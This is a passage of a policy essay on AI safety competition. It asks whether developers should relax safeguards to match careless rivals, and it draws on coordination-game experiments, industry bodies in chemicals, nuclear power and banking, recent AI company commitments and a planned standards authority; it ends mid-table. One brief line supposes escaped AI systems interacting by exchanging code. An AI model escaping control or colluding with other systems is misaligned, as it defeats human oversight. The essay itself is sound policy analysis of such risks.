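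Anthropic makes another promise without that condition. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything. A careless rival can't weaken this promise, because it applies only when a competitor does better.

The appendix doesn't stop Anthropic from pausing anyway. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that the company would "strongly consider" a pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. But it hasn't promised to pause in these situations, so outsiders can only hope that it will.

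OpenAI may change or remove its clause. Constantin reports that on August 18, 2026, the company announced it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as OpenAI's first model with critical hacking abilities. A regulator should check whether the rewritten version keeps the clause and still requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival.

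### Knowing whether the rival is really less protected

Before relaxing anything, a company would have to make three judgements. Williams and colleagues explain why each is difficult:

1. **Is the rival's model as dangerous?** Companies struggle to answer this even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model from the rival's announcements is harder, because companies may exaggerate.
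2. **Are the rival's safeguards really weaker?** Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't see all of them by using the model. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods.
3. **Would relaxing leave the total risk about the same?** The policies use words such as "small" and "meaningful" without defining them.

If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. The errors are also likely to favour relaxing its safeguards, because a company under competitive pressure has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's. Such a company could easily misread CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which came from a downloaded copy without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service.

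### When matching a rival adds risk

A company that correctly judges its rival's safeguards to be weaker can still increase the total risk by lowering its own to match. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know about it or can always switch. They also think a second unprotected model would probably help attackers, since one model may be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

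Suppose that 100 criminals want help with a fraud. Sixty of them first try the careful company's model because it is better known, and it refuses 54. Half of those 54 give up and the other half move to the careless company's model, which refuses nobody. The other 40 criminals use the careless model from the start. In total, 73 get help: 6 from the careful company's model and 67 from the careless company's. If the careful company now removes its safeguards, all 100 get help. The increase is:

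Extra criminals helped = number the safeguards had stopped × share who would have given up

Here that is 54 × 50%, or 27. It would be zero only if everyone who was refused went elsewhere, as in the strict weakest-link formula.

Matching a rival's weaker safeguards has a much larger effect on everyday harms. Williams and colleagues give examples such as bad health advice and chatbots that worsen users' mental health. In the earlier example, a careful company with 500 million users caused 500 harms, and a careless one with 10 million users caused 200. If the careful company let its rate rise to the careless company's 20 per million, it would cause 10,000 harms, and the total would rise from 700 to 10,200. Bad advice harms the users who receive it even if another company's chatbot would have given them the same advice.

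The risk of losing control of an AI system also rises. By the earlier formula for accidents, two companies with a 1% risk each have a total risk of 1.99%. If one had kept its risk to 0.1%, the total would have been 1.10%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might interact, for example by exchanging code, which would make the danger greater than these totals.

The increase is easy to miss when companies relax one at a time. Suppose that one company has a risk of 1% and four have a risk of 0.1%, and the four match the careless one in turn:

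| Companies with a 1% risk | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |

Each company adds less than one percentage point and might honestly call that small. Together they more than triple the danger.

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest for protection against theft. If anyone can download a model with the same abilities, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one, and its developer could reasonably spend less on guarding it. Google DeepMind's remaining clause is close to this case. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also seems to let companies take open models into account when deciding on security, according to Williams and colleagues, but it is less clear whether the code allows this for other safeguards.

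Relaxing safeguards could also leave a company legally exposed. If it introduced a safeguard because it recognised a danger, it can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. Courts might not accept a rival's carelessness as a defence either. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who became ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold them all liable.

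### How groups sink to the lowest level

People can end up matching the lowest standard even when all of them would prefer a high one. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this experimentally in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, every member of a group privately chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each person then earned:

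Payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × lowest choice in the group − $0.10 × own choice

Some of the possible payoffs were:

| Own choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | Impossible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible | $0.70 |

Everyone earns the most if the whole group chooses 7. But once everyone has settled on any one number, nobody can earn more by changing alone. A group can therefore get stuck at 1, where each person earns $0.60 less per round than at 7.

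Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, seeing the lowest choice after each one. In the first round, 31% of the players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% chose 1, and the lowest choice was 1 in every group. Pairs did far better, and when the same two people kept playing together, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7.

A simplified version shows why size matters so much. Suppose that the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 earns a certain $0.70, while choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 if anyone doesn't. It is therefore worth choosing 7 only if the chance that all the others will is above 50%. The more people there are, the surer a player must be of each of them:

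| Group size | Required chance that each other person chooses 7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 15 | 95% |

Harrison and Hirshleifer's more encouraging results for weakest-link goods came from two-player experiments, so they may be a poor guide to an industry with half a dozen frontier developers.

Everyone in the game lost money when the lowest choice fell, including whoever had made it, whereas a careless AI developer may lose almost nothing. That should make AI companies more likely than the players to lower their safeguards. Two other differences should have the opposite effect. Effort above the group's lowest was wasted in the game, but a careful developer's safeguards still prevent accidents and stop some criminals. Companies can also talk to each other, which the players could not.

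Several changes to the game help groups keep effort high. When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, most people chose 7, but effort fell again once the cost returned. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-play Communication*, Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found that groups did much better if members could first announce their intentions, even though the announcements weren't binding. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Roberto Weber started with pairs and slowly added people who knew how the group had played so far. Some of his groups kept effort high with 12 members.

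A group stuck at low effort can recover. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper increased the reward for coordinating in such groups. Effort rose, and it mostly stayed high after they reduced the reward again. A large increase worked no better than a small one. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel let players choose whom to interact with. Even large groups then reached the highest effort level, because careful players could avoid careless ones. AI companies can avoid careless suppliers and partners, but they remain exposed to the risks from a careless competitor's model.

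### Whether one company should hold back alone

A company that keeps its safeguards may still wonder whether to slow down when its rivals don't. Many people who build AI think they can't do so alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole frontier.

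Anthropic's version of the argument is that a careful company that stops will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The weakness is that every company, including the least careful, can make the same argument about the others. If they all act on it, nobody slows down, even if they would all prefer to. Williams and colleagues similarly object that matching lets the least responsible company set the standard for the rest.

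How much a company loses by holding back also depends on how long it does so, and there were several short pauses in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said in August that the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability had shown growing risks. The company paused some of its training for about two weeks, and later stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

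On November 30 Anthropic announced a six-week delay, which it may extend in January. Reports differ about what it delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a postponed release and limits on employees' use of the model, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training its next generation of models. Six weeks is a little under half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed leaders in December, but Anthropic's lead over other closed developers may be much shorter.

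Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company. But this is a single price movement, not adjusted for the rest of the market, and Amodei also proposed new laws in the same essay, so the rise can't show that restraint benefits a company financially.

The pauses also suggest that companies might wait longer if their rivals had to do the same. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic will try 14 days on its own.

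#### Whether a good example pulls rivals up

Amodei would respond to a careless rival with what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity makes others copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

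For example, in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He also accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a cost (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Johnson reports that Anthropic had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture in place by the end of November.

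The example is limited evidence for the theory because OpenAI had just had serious incidents of its own and was already discussing a slower pace, so it might have brought in evaluators anyway. It is also one of the more careful companies by the published scores. The evidence would be stronger if xAI or Mistral, which failed in the Future of Life Institute's index, adopted a burdensome practice because Anthropic had.

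Critics object that the same example makes rivals go faster. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if practices at the top are still far from adequate, the added influence does not justify the added speed, especially since Amodei agrees that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to improve their chances of a job at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance.

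Some of the doubts about Anthropic come from people who have worked there. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, and that some of them argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that month said Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Its organisers also cited the February rewrite, in which they say Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

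Former employees know more than outsiders about how a company makes decisions, but neither they nor Amodei can observe how fast its rivals would have moved without it. A researcher could get closer to an answer by listing the safety practices and technical advances that Anthropic introduced first, then measuring how long each competitor took to copy them. If competitors copied the advances within months but took years to copy the safety practices, or never did, the critics would have the better case.

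### Deciding which safeguards to keep

A developer can decide about most individual safeguards without settling the difficult dispute over pausing. It should keep those that prevent accidents and everyday harms, because they are just as useful whatever a rival does. It can consider relaxing a safeguard against misuse or theft if a rival's model already gives the same people the same help with the same task. Even then, it should first estimate how many of the people it now stops would give up rather than switch to the rival's model.

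If a company wants to relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, an outside tester should check the rival's model, since the company stands to benefit from finding that the rival's safeguards are weaker. The company should publicly name the model and the task, and set a date to review the decision. If the rival later improves its safeguards and the company forgets to restore its own, the company will become the least careful developer and attackers will switch to its model.

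## Building an industry body that raises the lowest standard

A careful developer can't make a rival adopt its safeguards. An industry body might be able to, if membership is worth more to the rival than the safeguards cost. Chemical companies, nuclear power operators and banks have all set up such bodies, with very different results.

### What members get that outsiders don't

The economist James Buchanan worked out the basic theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). It covers club goods such as a swimming pool that several families pay for together. Each new family lowers the others' share of the bill but makes the pool more crowded. If the pool costs F a year, n families share it, and each family adds c to everyone's crowding costs, then:

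Cost per family = F/n + c × n

The cost to each family is lowest when n, the number of families, is the square root of F/c. For a pool that costs $100,000 a year, with a crowding cost of $10, the best number is 100 families, who each bear $2,000. With 50 or 200 families, each would bear $2,500. The club can choose its size only because it can keep other people out.

Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski applied the theory to voluntary environmental programmes in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). Members pay to do more than the law requires, and in return they can use the programme's name, which customers and officials take as a sign of good conduct. Unlike a pool, the name doesn't get crowded as more members share it, and it may even become better known. The danger is that some members will use the name without doing what the programme requires.

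Prakash and Potoski's main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. In their studies of more than 3,000 American plants, certified plants reduced pollution more than others and complied better with government rules. Certification is voluntary, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of company that seeks it. But the researchers controlled for each plant's earlier record, and the results suggest that a voluntary club can improve conduct even when its only check is an audit.

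### Why better inspections can drive careless companies away

An industry body can fail because careless companies stay out, or because they join and break the rules. Solving one of these problems can cause the other.

Suppose membership of a safety body is worth $60 million a year to an AI company, because business customers prefer members. A careful company already does most of what the body requires, so it can meet the standard for another $10 million and gains by joining. A careless company would have to spend $90 million. It could save that money by joining and cheating, but would lose $300 million in fines and future business if the body caught it. The table shows the careless company's expected gain or loss in millions of dollars a year. In the last two rows, staying out costs it $50 million, for example because insurers charge non-members more.

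| Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of staying out | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −30 | +30 | 0 | Join and cheat |
| 40% | 0 | −30 | −60 | 0 | Stay out |
| 10% | 50 | −30 | +30 | −50 | Join and cheat |
| 40% | 50 | −30 | −60 | −50 | Join and comply |

If a company loses nothing by staying out of the industry body, better inspections only mean that a member that breaks the rules ends up outside it. That may satisfy members who want to protect their reputation, but the company's model is as dangerous as before. A careless company improves only when the body is likely to catch violations and the company would lose a lot by staying out.

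The body could instead lower its standard until the careless company found it affordable. It would then have more members but require less of each, and some careful companies might reduce their precautions to the new minimum.

Cheating can also drive out honest members. Suppose a third of members cheat, customers find out, and the value of membership falls by a third, to $40 million. A company that spends $45 million to meet the standard would now do better to leave. Its departure raises the proportion of members who cheat, which makes membership worth even less to the others.

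### Responsible Care, which began without outside checks

The American chemical industry's trade association required its members to adopt the codes of conduct of the Responsible Care programme, which covered matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first, members assessed their own progress without outside checks. Accidents at members' plants did less damage to other companies' share prices under the programme, but that doesn't show that members behaved better.

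Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested members' conduct in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used reports that American factories must file with the government about the hazardous chemicals they release. Their data covered about 3,600 plants, belonging to roughly 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They proceeded as follows:

1. They weighted each plant's releases by how toxic the chemicals were.
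2. They compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same industry.
3. They compared how this measure changed at members' and non-members' plants.

If the programme worked, members should have improved faster than non-members once it began. King and Lenox found no sign of that, and some of their results suggested that members improved more slowly. Chemical companies in general were reducing their releases at the time, so the association could truthfully advertise its members' progress even if the programme had not contributed to it. An AI body could easily do the same, because safety techniques tend to improve every year.

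Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that heavier polluters were more likely to take part in Responsible Care. A forestry programme that expelled companies for breaking its rules tended to attract cleaner ones.

Later research is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants at other companies between 1988 and 2001. Their *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

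One possible explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Members may have used the programme to learn how to prevent their own losses. If so, a similar body for AI might help developers stop their models from damaging the developers' own systems or annoying customers, but do little to stop criminals from using the models against other people.

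The association later made outside certification compulsory. King and Lenox's results therefore apply to a programme without inspections or real penalties, not to industry bodies in general.

### How nuclear operators police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months later. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

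About every two years, the institute sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to each plant to watch people work, interview them and check records. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly rated plant has to face the others. The companies' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

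Even this did not always work without a regulator. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and both the chairman and the president left in 1988. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

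A typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but no more than once or twice a year by the early 1990s. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this drop the institute caused, because the regulator tightened its rules in the same period, equipment improved, and every operator had joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The institute's inspections can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the regulator had noticed.

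AI companies would find some of this harder to copy. Most power companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant was not visiting a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic could learn commercially valuable information. An AI body would therefore need its own inspectors, or outside ones bound by strict confidentiality. Confidential inspection would still be a good way to check the security of model weights, which outsiders can't judge at present.

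#### Sharing the bill for an accident

American reactor operators also have to help pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to 2065, compensation comes from two layers:

- The operator must have $500 million of insurance for each site.
- If the damage is greater, the operators of all large reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. They pay in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year.

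The two layers together can provide about $16.3 billion, counting roughly 95 reactors in the pool and a 5% surcharge the law allows. If an accident caused $2 billion of harm, the operator's insurance would pay the first $500 million and the pool would pay the other $1.5 billion, or about $16 million per reactor. No accident has yet cost enough to draw on the pool.

Pooling costs in this way makes sense only when members can watch each other, because on its own it could encourage carelessness. A company with one reactor would pay only about 1% of the shared bill for its own accident, and its competitors would pay the rest. The competitors therefore have a strong reason to inspect the company, and the institute gives them a way to do so.

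A similar pool for AI would help when developers can't pay for the harm they cause. If six companies each promised up to $5 billion, victims could claim up to $30 billion, but that is only 15% of the harm in Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe. The six would also have to agree on which accidents the pool covers. It is easy to tell which reactor has leaked, but victims of a computer break-in may never find out which model the criminals used, and that model may belong to a company outside the pool.

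### The bank that nobody would clear for

Fifty-two banks founded the New York Clearing House in 1853 without a regulator's backing. Until then, each bank had to settle its customers' cheques separately with every other bank, which meant settlements between as many as 1,326 pairs of banks. The Clearing House replaced these with a single daily exchange, and a bank that lost access to it would have struggled to do business.

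In return, the Clearing House could demand regular statements of members' finances, send in examiners, and fine or expel a member. It also issued emergency loans during panics, as the economist Gary Gorton describes in *Clearing Houses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985). If a borrower failed and its collateral was worth too little, all the members shared the loss, so they had good reason to check on each other, as reactor operators do.

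The panic of 1907 showed the strength and the limits of this system. When depositors lost confidence in the Mercantile National Bank, the Clearing House inspected the bank's books and agreed to help only if its directors resigned, including its president, the copper speculator F. Augustus Heinze. The Clearing House had much less influence over the trust companies, which competed with banks for deposits but held smaller cash reserves. In 1903 it had told trust companies that cleared their cheques through a member bank to hold more cash, but most gave up the service instead.

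Some trust companies found other ways to clear their cheques. The Knickerbocker Trust used a member of the clearing house, the National Bank of Commerce, which announced on October 21, 1907 that it would stop clearing the Knickerbocker's cheques. The next day, depositors withdrew about $8 million in a few hours and the Knickerbocker closed. The panic spread, and soon the clearing house's members had to limit withdrawals too. The stricter rule of 1903 had made the clearing house safer, but it couldn't protect members from companies that chose to stay outside.

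The three bodies compare as follows:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | New York Clearing House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory for members of the trade association, but a company could leave | Every American nuclear operator belongs | Members vetted applicants |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams that include peers, about every two years | Regular financial statements, and examiners when needed |
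| Sanction | Expulsion, in theory | A poor rating in front of peers, and higher premiums | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Outside backing | None for the codes | A regulator that can close a plant | None in law, but banks needed to clear cheques |

### What AI companies have promised so far

AI companies' voluntary promises resemble Responsible Care in its early years. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) listed promises that companies intended to keep until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The commitments included no inspections or penalties, and several companies never published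 a framework.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six had published frameworks by the time the Forum surveyed them. That is a better record than the Seoul signatories' as a group, though the six are among the richest companies in the industry and could easily afford to write a policy.

The survey left open whether companies should measure marginal risk against a fixed date or against competitors' latest models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline could put careful companies at a disadvantage, while a moving one could let risk rise gradually. An industry body could settle this by choosing one date for everyone, so that companies could no longer use a careless rival's latest release as an excuse to take more risk.

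The most recent American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

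*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each signatory of the accord has now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the standards are internal, six auditors could approve six different levels of care.

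LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### The plan for a standards body

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body closer to a real club, modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can expel firms, which usually ends their business because the law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

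Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how an AI version would work:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and whichever country it comes from.
2. Developers of these models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body and government agencies test for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
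4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States.

The industry would probably provide most of the body's funding, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

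The heads of the three leading companies, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

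The government's part in the plan soon met opposition. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. But Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. A draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected publicly. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

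The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already been talking, and OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. At the end of September, its enforcement powers were still undefined (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

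The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. 李 reports that the founders had not decided whether it should run its own tests. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough.

Certifying auditors may be the most useful of these jobs in the short term. The accord's six signatories will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. If a body could withdraw their certification, they would have more incentive to be strict. But the authority is unlikely to exist by the accord's deadline, so the first audits will probably go ahead without this check.

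### Who is outside, and what they would lose

The least careful developers are the ones least likely to belong to any of these groups:

| Company | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planning the standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
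| Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

The three companies planning the authority have the three highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Of the four with the lowest scores (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), only xAI has signed the accord. The authority's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, though their models could come under its standards later if they reach the threshold, according to 李. The founders had not decided who could become a member.

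A company currently loses very little by staying out of an industry body. Hassabis expects that in the voluntary stage of his plan, developers will value the "significant prestige" of being called a Frontier Lab. Prestige might attract Meta or Amazon, which sell to large businesses, but probably not a start-up that competes on price or on having few restrictions. It also wouldn't reward care, since a company would earn it by building a powerful enough model.

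In the compulsory stage, a company that refused the tests would lose the American market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that this is the only reason the plan gives foreign companies to submit. The threat would be a strong incentive for a company that sells access to a closed model. If the model were open-weight, the ban could stop American businesses from building it into their products, which would reduce everyday harms, but a criminal could still download it from a foreign website.

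That stage depends on the government. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body and oversee it, according to Fortune (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, two of which rely on independent organisations to check developers. If either of those two became law, a standards authority that was already running could apply for the work. The government has also intervened without new laws, temporarily banning exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 (ITPro). But developers can't easily prepare for improvised decisions, so such decisions are a poor substitute for the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant.

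Until a law passes, the founders would have to use commercial pressure on developers that stay out. Large customers could buy only from members. Insurers could charge members less if the authority shared its inspection results with them. Cloud companies could refuse to host models that had not passed the tests, which would be the closest equivalent to losing access to the Clearing House. Amazon and Microsoft run two of the largest cloud businesses, so persuading them to join may matter more than adding another careful developer.

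### Competition, newcomers and the law

The more a company loses by staying out of the industry body, the more the body could harm competition. American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to shut out another company or hold back their products. An agreement to delay releases, even for safety, is therefore much riskier legally than an agreement on how to test a model, which is fairly safe. The founders would need advice from antitrust officials or an exemption from Congress before agreeing to any delay.

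In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas broker, without telling him why or letting him respond. The Supreme Court accepted that the Exchange needed to discipline people but ruled that it had broken antitrust law by doing so without a fair procedure. An AI body that wants its sanctions to survive in court should publish its standards, tell a company what it is accused of, and give it a hearing before someone other than its competitors.

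Established companies may also write rules that suit themselves. Testing that costs $10 million would take 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year, but 10% for one with $100 million. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry the body could become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-model developers. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which partly answers this objection, but the body would decide where the frontier begins. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help small companies, as would giving independent experts a majority on the board. Even with both changes, the founders would keep the advantage of having designed the first tests around their own models.

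The most serious objection to voluntary bodies is that they delay laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies improve just enough that campaigners no longer think a law is worth fighting for. The public can still benefit, because it gets some improvement without the cost of a political battle. They also found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where environmental groups had more members, which suggests that companies do more when the threat of a law is believable.

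The accord has given Trump something to cite while he opposes federal legislation. Duball reports that one critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself would reduce the danger. The companies' 2023 promises were also supposed to last only until regulation replaced them, and more than three years later Congress still hadn't passed a major law on frontier AI. But the promises may not be the cause, since Congress was also divided over what a law should contain. The accord hasn't stopped legislators from proposing laws, since the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe appeared two months after the companies signed it.

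The nuclear institute shows that an industry body can work alongside a regulator for decades. A careful developer can publicly support a law while helping to build the body, so that the body is less likely to delay legislation. Legislators can ask for evidence that the body has changed anything, so its founders should have an independent tester such as CAISI measure members' and non-members' safeguards before the standards take effect and every year afterward. If members improve no faster than non-members, as King and Lenox found in the chemical industry, Congress will have evidence that it shouldn't wait for the body before passing a law.

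## Choosing between rules for every developer and rules for the most advanced

A government can fine a careless company or order its model off the market, whereas an industry body can only make membership attractive. Discussions of AI law often contrast frontier-focused oversight, which applies only to developers or models above a size or capability threshold, with a safety floor, which is a minimum standard that every covered developer must meet.

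These aren't really alternatives, because they answer different questions. Frontier-focused oversight is about whom the rules cover, and a safety floor is about how much they demand. A law can cover half a dozen companies and still set a floor among them, while a law that covers every developer in a country may ask for nothing more than a web page. Existing and proposed rules include all four combinations:

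| Coverage | Company writes its own plan | Government sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most advanced developers | California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws | The proposed SAFE AI Act |
| Developers of any size | The EU rule that makers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy | California's companion-chatbot law, with its reminders to children every three hours |

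A careless company can write an undemanding plan and follow it fully. A government standard prevents this, but only if the government knows what to require.

### What the laws demand

Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. All three state laws set a threshold based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act does too, but its threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test.

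| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
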